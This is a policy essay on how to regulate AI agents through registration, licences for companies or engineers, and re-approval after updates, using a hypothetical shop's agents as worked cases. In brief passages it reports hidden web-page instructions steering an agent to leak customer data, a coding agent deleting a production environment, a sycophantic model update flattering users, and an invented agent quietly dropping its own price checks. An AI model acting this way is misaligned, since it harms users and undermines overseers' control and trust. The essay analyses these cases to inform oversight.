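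Strict rules might also push agents abroad. According to a Fortune article (2026) promoting the Delaware proposal, automated commerce will move offshore if the United States does not offer it a legal home. Delaware would limit participants' liability only inside a supervised trial and only if they followed the rules.

### Responsibility and safety

An accurate entry for the refund agent would show that the shop was responsible for it, but not whether the agent might pay out ten times too much. Customers could still mistake registration for approval, as can happen with medical devices. Hadfield responds that lawmakers can build safety requirements on registration, and that a supervisor could then revoke the registration of any agent that failed to meet them.

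Revocation comes too late if nobody notices the problem in time. Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring and enforcement may not work well against agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Knight Capital's erroneous orders did their damage in under an hour, even though anyone could have identified the firm behind them.

Desai and Riedl (2026) would rather solve such problems through software design than apply rules written for people. They point to client-server architecture, in which one program makes requests and another decides whether to carry them out. The payment system that caps the refund agent's spending works this way. But the shop sets that cap, and customers and suppliers have no say in it and may not know it exists. A register that recorded an agent's authority would let them check the agent's limits before relying on its promises.

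## Who would hold the licence for an AI agent?

Several companies usually share control of an AI agent, so a licence for any one of them leaves gaps. If the company that trained the model holds the licence, a supervisor can check that company's security and staff, but not the smaller businesses that turn the model into an agent. Licensing individual engineers could cover those businesses too, but the supervisor would then have to decide which engineer is mainly responsible. That is difficult when several companies contribute and AI writes much of the code.

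### The argument for regulating the company

Some products change so quickly that regulators may do better to oversee the company that makes them. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate this by comparing drug makers with banks. A pill that has left the factory does not normally become more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so US drug regulation starts with the individual drug. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail, so many financial rules apply to the bank itself and depend on features such as its size.

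Ball and Ramakrishnan think advanced AI is more like banking. An AI company keeps running its models after release, and attackers keep finding new ways to trick the models. For example, hidden instructions on a web page might make an agent reveal a customer's data, even if the model had passed every test before release.

They also argue that rules based on a model's features soon go out of date. SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That month, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Such models also do better with more time to think, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

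Even counting the compute used to train a model is difficult. A law would have to specify whether the total includes compute used to generate artificial training data with another model, to restart a run that crashed, or to run an experiment that was abandoned. If two states chose different answers, the same model could be covered in only one of them. Automated research makes the problem worse, because if a covered model discovers a training method that needs less compute, its developer could use that method to train a powerful successor below the threshold.

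Other risks do not come from a model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, or a poorly vetted employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Risks can also come from a combination of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the two together might not be.

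They therefore want the rules to apply to companies that spend heavily on AI. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US companies are at the frontier. Startups would have no new paperwork, and the government could concentrate its few experts on the companies that matter most. If the rules instead covered any company whose models show dangerous abilities, companies would have a reason not to look for those abilities.

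Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a trigger for regulation, not a licence, and take no position on how strict the rules should be. Covered companies might only have to disclose new capabilities at regular intervals, or the government might treat them like nuclear power plants, with operating licences, constant inspection, security clearances and compulsory training for operators. Their argument is a reason for a regulator to look at the whole company, but not by itself a reason to make the company wait for permission.

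Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on the subject in 2023, reported doubts about requiring licences to train frontier models, because good practice was still immature, agencies lacked expertise, and developers might find ways to build systems that the rules did not cover. A registry of large models seemed more feasible. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) also warns that giving oversight to a few licensed intermediaries could slow the spread of defensive AI. This objection concerns auditors, but it would apply equally to a developer's licence if a small security company needed one to build an agent that finds weaknesses in its customers' networks.

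### Does size pick out the dangerous companies?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published a month before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, called general thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable". Small companies can build influential and possibly risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by number of employees, while a huge company in another industry could come under the rules for experimenting with AI. In its comments on the report, the Institute for Law & AI agreed that thresholds based on computing power, combined with other measures, were preferable for now.

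Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger deals with part of this objection. It counts only spending on advanced AI, so it would not cover a supermarket chain that tries out a chatbot, and Anthropic could not avoid it by having few employees. A company that trained a capable model cheaply would still not be covered. The California report suggests using computing power at most as a first filter.

Lawmakers and commentators have proposed other measures of size. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill with a much lower spending limit. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* discusses the revenue limit in California's law on frontier AI. In a draft statute of his own, Ball counts users. Each measure leaves out a different kind of company:

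| Measure | Companies it covers | A company it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending, high limit | Those that spent over $1 billion on advanced AI last year, or plan to this year | One that trains a capable model cheaply |
| Spending, low limit (Michigan) | Those that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model | One that builds agents on rented models |
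| Revenue (California) | Frontier developers with over $500 million a year from all their business | A well-funded laboratory with little to sell |
| Users (Ball's draft) | Developers with an average of at least 25 million US users a month | One that sells a powerful agent to a few thousand businesses |

In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, the venture capital firm a16z prefers revenue-based thresholds because they protect small companies from costs that larger rivals can absorb. The firm would benefit because it invests in startups. *Out of Control* objects that economists generally dislike such thresholds, which impose different costs on companies doing the same work. They also create a cliff, where one more dollar of revenue brings a whole set of duties.

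Companies near a spending limit could adjust their accounts to stay under it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide much of their work if the rules left out discarded experiments and repeated training runs. A company that spent $600 million on a final model and $500 million on failed attempts would exceed a $1 billion limit if both counted, but would be far below it if only the final model did.

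A company might also divide its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be conspicuous because so few companies are near the frontier. But outsiders cannot easily see what a company spends on research. The California report warns, citing New York's experience with an earlier AI rule, that many companies may do nothing if they alone decide whether a rule covers them.

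### Small companies with dangerous agents

The main weakness of a size test is that a small company can assemble a dangerous agent without training a model. Ten people could rent a leading model, connect it to hacking tools and let it run unsupervised for days. If they spent $5 million a year, they would be at 0.5 per cent of the $1 billion limit. California's and New York's laws would also exclude them because, as CSIS notes, those laws put duties only on model developers.

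In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) criticise the state laws on the grounds that an agent's risks may appear only after someone puts it to work. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small vending business. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. An inspector who had seen it only at Anthropic would have judged it too favourably.

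Supporters of regulating large developers can argue that ten people who rent a company's model depend on that company, which can set conditions, look for signs of hacking and cut them off. A regulator could require the company to do these things. This works while the model stays on the company's computers, but not if the ten people download an openly available one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for the largest companies may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer for those models. They would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They warn that strict controls on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

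Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, shares their view that thresholds based on training computation will become outdated as developers find other ways to improve their models. But Caputo expects many more companies to reach the frontier if progress depends less on enormous training runs. If so, the change that makes model thresholds obsolete would also make a short list of large companies less complete.

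The rules could instead depend on performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Because the definition includes systems, it could cover a small company's agent as well as the model inside it. But a company might not know whether the rules applied until it had tested the finished product, and the boundary would move whenever a competitor released something better. The paper acknowledges problems with such limits, which help explain why laws more often use computing power, revenue or spending.

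### Licensing the engineer

An engineer's licence would apply however small the employer was. Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, argues for one in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*. Anyone building commercial AI products would need standard training and proof of competence, and would have to follow technical and ethical standards. A federal board would issue the licences, and a tribunal could suspend or remove engineers who did careless work. People harmed by that work could sue for malpractice, as patients sue doctors.

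Sharma thinks much of the harm from AI begins with bad engineering. During the Covid-19 pandemic, companies and researchers built hundreds of tools to diagnose the disease or predict its course, some in four weeks. One review of 62 such models found none fit for clinical use, and reviewers found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested them. A competence requirement could plausibly prevent some such errors. Sharma has no evidence that licensed engineers would have made fewer, since there was no licensed group to compare.

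The licence is also meant to give engineers power over their employers. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean malpractice, and Sharma wants an AI engineer to be able to refuse an unsafe release on the same grounds. Sharma prefers this to licensing companies or models, which would push talented people towards the biggest companies. An engineer could take a personal licence to a new company and show it to investors. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the other bills in Congress include the idea, although Fordham reports that a witness raised it at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing. TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* proposes a voluntary pledge, the "Hinton Oath", but no board could stop someone who broke it from working.

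Sharma discusses several well-known drawbacks of licensing, including that members of a profession can use it to keep out competitors. Cosmetologists in the United States need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, a difference that is hard to justify by the danger to the public. Sharma would give the board as many lay members as practising engineers and rely on competition law to prevent abuse.

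Weak enforcement is harder to fix. Sharma concedes that state medical boards lack the staff and money to monitor doctors properly, and proposes funding the AI board better. As with financial advisers, a licence that nobody revokes gives its holder little reason to defy an employer.

The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that a professional standard suits AI engineers, because the field is new and its members have not agreed on how to do the work. Sharma replies that forming a profession would force them to agree, and that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. This reply is reasonable for basic errors, such as failing to test a medical tool properly, but weaker for frontier models. Experts disagree about which tests would reveal a danger in those models, so a tribunal cannot easily judge whether an engineer took proper care.

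Sharma would exempt academic research and open-source projects from licensing, because the engineers who work on them do not offer a product to the public. The people who wrote OpenClaw would therefore probably not need a licence, however widely their agent spread.

### The exam that few engineers took

The United States has tried a licensing exam for software engineers. States license professional engineers, such as those who design bridges, and most candidates sit exams run by a national body, NCEES. In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers. Candidates there could qualify on experience alone until 2006, after which they had to take an exam in another branch of engineering until a software exam began in 2013. Ten state licensing boards had written in support of creating the software exam, according to C+S Engineer Media's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software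 engineering*.

NCEES counted only 81 candidates over the first five sittings of its software engineering exam, and only 19 registered for April 2018. Its rules require a review of any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two sittings in a row. After that review, NCEES decided to end the exam after the April 2019 sitting. In April 2017 the software exam had 15 first-time candidates, while the chemical engineering exam had 317, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018).

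Tim Miller, NCEES's director of exam services, gave two explanations. Few people with software degrees were taking the fundamentals exam, which comes earlier in an engineer's career, so few were likely to go on to take the professional one. State boards also were not regulating software engineering, which made it "tough to get people to take the exam". Engineers could build almost any software without the licence, so they had little reason to study for it.

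This record is stronger evidence against a voluntary licence than against a compulsory one. The US exam for trading developers has candidates because the people it covers need to pass it to do their jobs. But the software exam shows that a licence needs a lot of groundwork. The organisations behind it began promoting licensing in 2007, six years before the first sitting, and employers and state boards still gave people little reason to take the exam.

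### One refund agent and four companies

Suppose the online shop buys its refund agent from a software company with twelve employees. That company, the builder, rents the model from a large AI company. The builder's engineers use a coding agent to write the program that sends refunds through a payment company's software. The shop's manager then writes the refund agent's instructions, including "refund anything under £50 without asking".

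Because of a fault, the program treats a slow response from the payment system as a failed request and sends the request again. One busy Saturday, 1,000 customers each receive a £40 refund three times, so the shop pays out £120,000 instead of the £40,000 it owed. Every payment was under £50, so the agent followed its instructions.

| Company | Its part in the loss | Over a $1 billion spending limit? | Would someone there need Sharma's licence? |
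|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Its model judged each complaint correctly | Yes | Yes, to build the model |
| Builder | It released the faulty program | No | Yes, to build the agent |
| Payment company | It accepted the repeated requests | No | Only if the board counted its software as AI |
| Shop | It set no limit on total refunds | No | Only if writing instructions counted as AI engineering |

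A spending trigger would therefore reach only the AI company, whose model worked properly. EU law would treat the AI company as the provider of the model, the builder as the provider of the system, and the shop as the deployer. It gives payment companies and other makers of tools no role of their own. Gardhouse and colleagues say the law relies mainly on contracts to get information from these companies, and they call the result a "many-hands problem", in which nobody has a complete view of the risks or full responsibility for them.

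The shop could also become the agent's provider under the amended AI Act if it changed the agent's purpose to a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants. The builder would then have to share technical documents, explain known faults and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified, for example in its terms, that customers should not adapt the agent for high-risk uses. In that case, the shop could have a provider's duties but little of the information it needed to carry them out.

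The builder's lead engineer is the best candidate for the person "primarily responsible" for the faulty program, having directed the coding agent and been in a position to find the fault. Correcting it would also protect every other shop that used the same agent. FINRA's test for trading developers, if extended to shops, would cover the engineer. It would also cover whoever at the shop monitored the agent, as it does when a brokerage buys a finished algorithm. The engineer would understand the program but not the shop's busiest days, which the manager would know without understanding the program.

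An engineer could still be responsible for a program that a coding agent helped write. Sharma applies a rule from the 1981 collapse of a hotel walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The main engineer had approved an unsafe change by word of mouth, assuming that a colleague would check it. A professional committee held that the engineer whose seal approves a design is responsible for every part of it. Under the same rule, the builder's lead engineer would answer for the whole program, including the parts written by other people or by the coding agent.

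Checking all the code is difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues note that businesses now use AI agents widely to produce software. If the builder's coding agents wrote 20,000 lines a week and one engineer could check 200 lines an hour, a full check would take 100 hours, so the engineer would have to approve code that nobody had read. A tribunal could still fairly ask whether the engineer had tested what happened when the payment system was slow. That test would have taken minutes and exposed the fault.

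Sometimes an AI agent has no finished version to approve. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a production environment, a system that people were using. An agent with that kind of access can do damage between approvals. Responsibility would then fall more naturally on the person who gave it the access than on the person who approved the last release.

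The engineer's approval also cannot cover what the customer does later. The shop's manager could change "£50" to "£500" in a few seconds. Sharma thinks configuring a model probably counts as AI engineering, but leaves the boundary to the licensing board. If writing instructions counted, thousands of shop managers would need a licence, but if it did not, unlicensed people could change what a licensed engineer had approved.

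The builder could narrow this gap by fixing limits that its customers cannot raise, such as £100 for each refund and £2,000 in any hour. The engineer would then be responsible for the agent within those limits, and a shop that needed higher ones would have to ask the builder. Under the hourly limit, the faulty program would have needed 60 hours to pay out the £120,000 it sent that Saturday, which would have given the shop time to notice.

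## When does an updated agent need a new registration?

An engineer's approval and a register entry both describe an agent as it was on a particular day. Developers now change some agents several times a week, and the firms that use them, their suppliers and the agents themselves make further changes. If a purchasing agent changed 40 times in three months, its owner would have to make between 0 and 34 new filings, depending on the legal test. No existing test would reliably detect an unannounced model update or a rule that the agent wrote for itself.

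### What changes, and how often

Anthropic publishes a detailed record of changes to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. *Claude Code Release Pulse* (Alejandro AR, 2026), a count on a software company's blog, found 5,132 entries in 385 versions between April 2025 and 3 September 2026. The 27 versions from April 2025 had 56 entries, while the 28 from August 2026 had 735, or nearly 24 a day.

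Most recent entries fix faults, and many concern labels or billing, so the count overstates how often the agent's behaviour changes. It also leaves out whatever users change for themselves. But in the release notes for 30 October to 10 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) lists changes to all five parts of an agent:

| Part | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Fable 5.2 became the default Fable model, and users' saved choices of Fable 5.1 moved to the newer one, in some organisations only with permission | 9 November |
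| Instructions | When safeguards stop a helper agent, the main agent must retry with a narrower request or tell the user, instead of doing the work itself | 6 November |
| Tools | Two browser tools, which listed and started saved shortcuts, disappeared | 6 November |
| Permissions | In one version of the product, a session may send the user's other sessions 20 messages, up from 10, before it has to wait for the user | 9 November |
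| Memory | In some versions, the agent may continue a long, idle conversation from a summary instead of the full text | 30 October |

Claude Code can also extend itself by writing small add-ons called mods, which can call tools and attach text to the user's requests. On 4 November Anthropic began recording the user's answer when the agent asks to turn on a mod it has written. Five days later it let the agent turn on such mods without asking in two modes, including auto mode, in which an automatic check judges risky actions. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on three of Anthropic's plans since 14 August, according to Anthropic's *What's new* (2026). Mods can also now call tools without prompting the user for permission, even if the user has set a rule requiring a prompt, but outright bans still apply.

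If a register had recorded on 8 November that this agent asks permission before adding to itself, the entry would have been wrong the next day for anyone who updated the software and used either mode.

### Updates that passed their tests

In April 2025 OpenAI changed the behaviour of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, without changing its name. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It tried too hard to please people, flattering them but also fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions.

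OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and fresher data, that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

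The combined update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to launch. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

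A register that listed "GPT-4o" would have stayed accurate as the model changed. If OpenAI had been required to file each update, an official would have seen the same good test results and a few testers' vague doubts, and would probably have approved the update too. OpenAI concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and admitted that its release notes said too little about the changes.

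An agent had similar trouble a year later. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the agent's default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to shorten delays. It reversed this on 7 April because users preferred better answers.
- On 26 March it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
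- On 16 April it told the agent to write no more than 25 words between uses of its tools. Coding quality fell, by 3% on one test, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later.

A register of models would have shown none of these changes. A register of instructions would have shown the 25-word limit, but an official would have had little reason to object, since several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints were hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback.

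Both accounts come from the companies responsible, which chose what to disclose. Even so, they describe firms that missed the problem despite having skilled staff, extensive tests and a strong commercial interest in quality, and a smaller business is unlikely to do better.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment for a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

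*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, applies this definition to a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. If the retailer also starts using the system to analyse applicants' videos and judge existing staff for promotion, it has probably made a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer lowers the score needed for the shortlist using settings that the supplier provides, because the risks could change even though the code and training data have not. If the supplier replaces the underlying model with a newer one, the answer depends largely on whether the first assessment anticipated the change.

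A provider can therefore reduce its later work by describing expected changes broadly at the start. The Act allows this for systems that keep learning in use, provided the changes stay within what the provider determined and documented in advance.

CERRE also describes a hospital with four AI systems from different suppliers. One predicts each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that prediction to decide how readily to raise an alarm after surgery. The first supplier recalibrates its system on newer patients, as its change plan allows. The predictions become more accurate, but the alarm system may work less well because the scores now differ from those its supplier tested it on. The risk to patients has changed, even though neither supplier has necessarily made a substantial modification.

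The definition fits agents badly because it depends on comparing a changed system with the version that was assessed, and a general-purpose assistant has usually never been assessed. CERRE notes that such an agent might also begin to do high-risk work, such as sorting job applicants, without anyone having decided to use it for that.

The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on substantial modification among those the European Commission planned to issue during 2026. They were still in preparation in June, when CERRE's report appeared. CERRE wants the definition to exclude routine updates and the guidelines to list examples of what does and doesn't count. It suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether many small updates have together become a substantial one, although it warns that this would add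 to firms' work. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all benefit from a narrow definition, were among the members that supported or contributed to the project, but the report presents its views as the author's own.

### The FDA's plan in advance

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, lets makers of devices that use AI get future changes authorised in advance. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker submits a plan for the changes along with the device. If the agency accepts both, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission for each one.

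In the plan, the maker describes the specific changes it intends, sets out how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It sets the pass marks for the tests in advance, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. For example, a company whose software looks for strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. The plan could allow each new version only if it found at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans.

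Baumhardt (2025) reports in *Small Change* that the FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes in each plan. A request for permission to "improve the software" would not meet this recommendation. Jha, a consultancy writer, explains in *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* that changes outside the plan still need the FDA's review.

Under this approach, officials judge the type of change and the test once, at the start, and the maker then runs the test as often as it needs to. This suits a stroke detector because the detector does one job and experts can check its answers against patients' diagnoses. It is harder to set a pass mark for an agent that negotiates with suppliers by email.

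### Forty changes in one quarter

Suppose the online shop has a purchasing agent that compares suppliers' prices, orders stock and pays for it. The invented log below covers the first three months of 2028, when the EU's duties for the listed high-risk uses will be in force. The last five columns show how many of the changes would trigger each test.

| Change | Number | India | US | ESMA | EU AI Act | Advance plan |
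|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version with a new name | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unannounced model updates under the same name | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New buying rules in the instructions | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Edits to wording that the shop considers harmless | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Connections to a second wholesaler and a staffing agency | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| New supplier of price data | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
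| Software fixes unrelated to buying decisions | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Increases of 5% in the largest order the agent may place alone | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| End of a manager's approval for repeat orders | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Deletions of old records by staff | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Notes that the agent writes for its own later use | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 34 | 9 | 20 | 1 | 3 |

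Under India's rule, the shop would file every change it knew about, making 34 filings if the exchange exempted nothing. The American and European trading rules would lead to no filings. Under FINRA's definition of a significant modification, a registered person would have to be responsible for nine changes if the agent's English instructions count as code, or four if they do not. Under ESMA's list of changes, the shop would consider on 20 occasions whether to retest the agent, and would keep the results.

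The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include buying stock or, according to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, AI trading. But it does include selecting workers, and the staffing agency's website would let the agent choose between named people for temporary jobs. The shop would become the provider of a high-risk system, and would have to assess it and enter it in the EU's database. If the agent had been high-risk from the start, the newly named model, the two connections and the end of the manager's approval would probably have been four substantial modifications.

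The last column assumes that a supervisor requires a submission for each of the 20 changes on ESMA's list, except those covered by a plan it approved in advance. The plan allows new model versions, buying rules, price-data suppliers and limit increases of up to 5%. Before each change, the updated agent must decide 200 past orders again, and its choices must cost at most 2% more than those of the version it replaces. Seventeen changes pass, and the shop has to submit only the two connections and the end of the manager's approval.

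Now suppose that five items in the log did damage:

- After one of the unannounced model updates, the agent became more agreeable and started accepting extras that suppliers' salespeople offered.
- An edit to wording shortened "get three quotes for orders over £500" to "get quotes for orders over £500", and the agent began to stop after one.
- The new price data left out delivery charges, so the agent chose suppliers that cost more overall.
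- Ten increases of 5% raised the agent's limit from £2,000 to £3,258. In March it placed a pointless order for £3,200 that would once have gone to a manager.
- After several good deliveries from one supplier, the agent wrote itself a note to stop comparing that supplier's prices. The supplier then raised them by 15%.

Under India's rule, an official would see the edited instruction, the new price data and all ten increases. A careful official might notice the missing word "three". The increases would be harder to stop, because each application would be for only 5% more than the last. Approvals would also fall behind the changes. If each took a week and the shop had to wait for it before seeking the next, the quarter's changes would not all be approved until late August.

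A strict approval rule can also prolong the harm from a bad update. If undoing an update counted as a modification, OpenAI would have needed permission before it withdrew the new GPT-4o. An approval scheme would need an exception for going back to a version the supervisor had already approved.

FINRA's test would require a registered person to oversee nine changes, none of which did any damage. The edit to the quotes rule should have counted, since it altered the agent's logic, but the shop had classed it as harmless. The changes to the price data and the limit fall outside the test because its definition depends on code. The test therefore works only if the registered person also checks changes it doesn't cover and can recognise a harmful one.

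ESMA's test would probably reveal the fault in the price data, because the shop would retest the agent after changing supplier. It would reveal the growing limit only if the shop treated a 5% increase as material, or added up the increases as ESMA advises. For an agent, the definition could cover far more changes, because it includes any change that might alter behaviour, and Anthropic's 25-word instruction shows that a small wording edit can do so. If the shop retested after all eight wording edits, it would run 28 retests instead of 20. It would have to pay for each one, so it has a reason to read the definition narrowly.

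The EU's test would miss all five harmful changes because they concern ordinary stock. Even for a high-risk agent, the result would depend on what the provider had foreseen and whether it expected a change to matter. CERRE's periodic check could catch the ten increases if it took place before the £3,200 order.

Under the advance plan, each new version could spend 2% more than the one before, so after 17 changes the agent could be spending 40% more, with the shop following every step and passing every test. The supervisor could prevent this by requiring the shop to compare each version with the one the supervisor first approved, and by capping the total increase in the limit. The plan would also fail if the test measured the wrong thing. OpenAI's tests did not measure sycophancy, and 200 past orders might not include any in which a salesperson offered extras.

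All five tests would miss the unannounced model update and the agent's note, because each depends on someone at the shop knowing that something has changed. The shop could rent the model under a contract that required notice of every update or let the shop keep a fixed version. It could also require a person to approve each note before the agent used it, but the agent would learn more slowly, and staff who approved notes all day might stop reading them.

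None of the tests would help with a change that was never logged. If the shop used a separate system to forecast sales, an update to that system could make the purchasing agent order too much stock. The agent itself would not have changed, much like the alarm system in CERRE's hospital.

### The same quarter under a licence

If the shop held a firm licence, it would file nothing during the quarter, however many changes it made. Customers and suppliers would depend on the shop's process for making changes and on someone outside the shop checking it.

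A good process would check the agent even when nobody had logged a change. The shop could run the 200 past orders through the live agent every night and compare its choices with those of the last fully reviewed version. The missing quotes would probably show up within a day. The agent's note would too, if the test used the agent's real memory. The shop could also require a full review whenever a limit was 20% above its last reviewed value, which would have stopped the fourth increase.

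Nightly tests can also miss faults. Claude Code's memory bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a test that always started a new session would not have caught it. Anthropic's staff also struggled to reproduce the bug, partly because an internal experiment got in the way. The company has since promised to have more staff use the exact public version and to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's main instructions.

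AI may make checking every change less work. Anthropic later ran its own automated reviewer on the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the related code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. A similar reviewer could have compared the old and new versions of the shop's quotes rule in seconds. But if the shop used the same model to run the agent and to review it, both might miss the same mistake.

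A licence held only by the software company that built the agent would give little protection, because the shop itself raised the limit ten times and edited the quotes rule.

The supervisor would also have to look at the agent itself, because a log contains only what people knew to write down. An inspector who read only the shop's records would find 34 changes, all apparently in order. An inspector who also compared those records with the live agent would find the four notes, which no entry accounts for, and see that the limit was 63% higher than at the last full review. But an annual inspection might come nine months after the £3,200 order.

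The two unannounced model updates would be the hardest to find, because the shop's records and the agent's settings would show the same model name before and after. Only the AI company would know the dates. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT. If AI companies did the same for every model they rent out, an inspector could check their announcements against the shop's log and ask what the shop had tested after each one.
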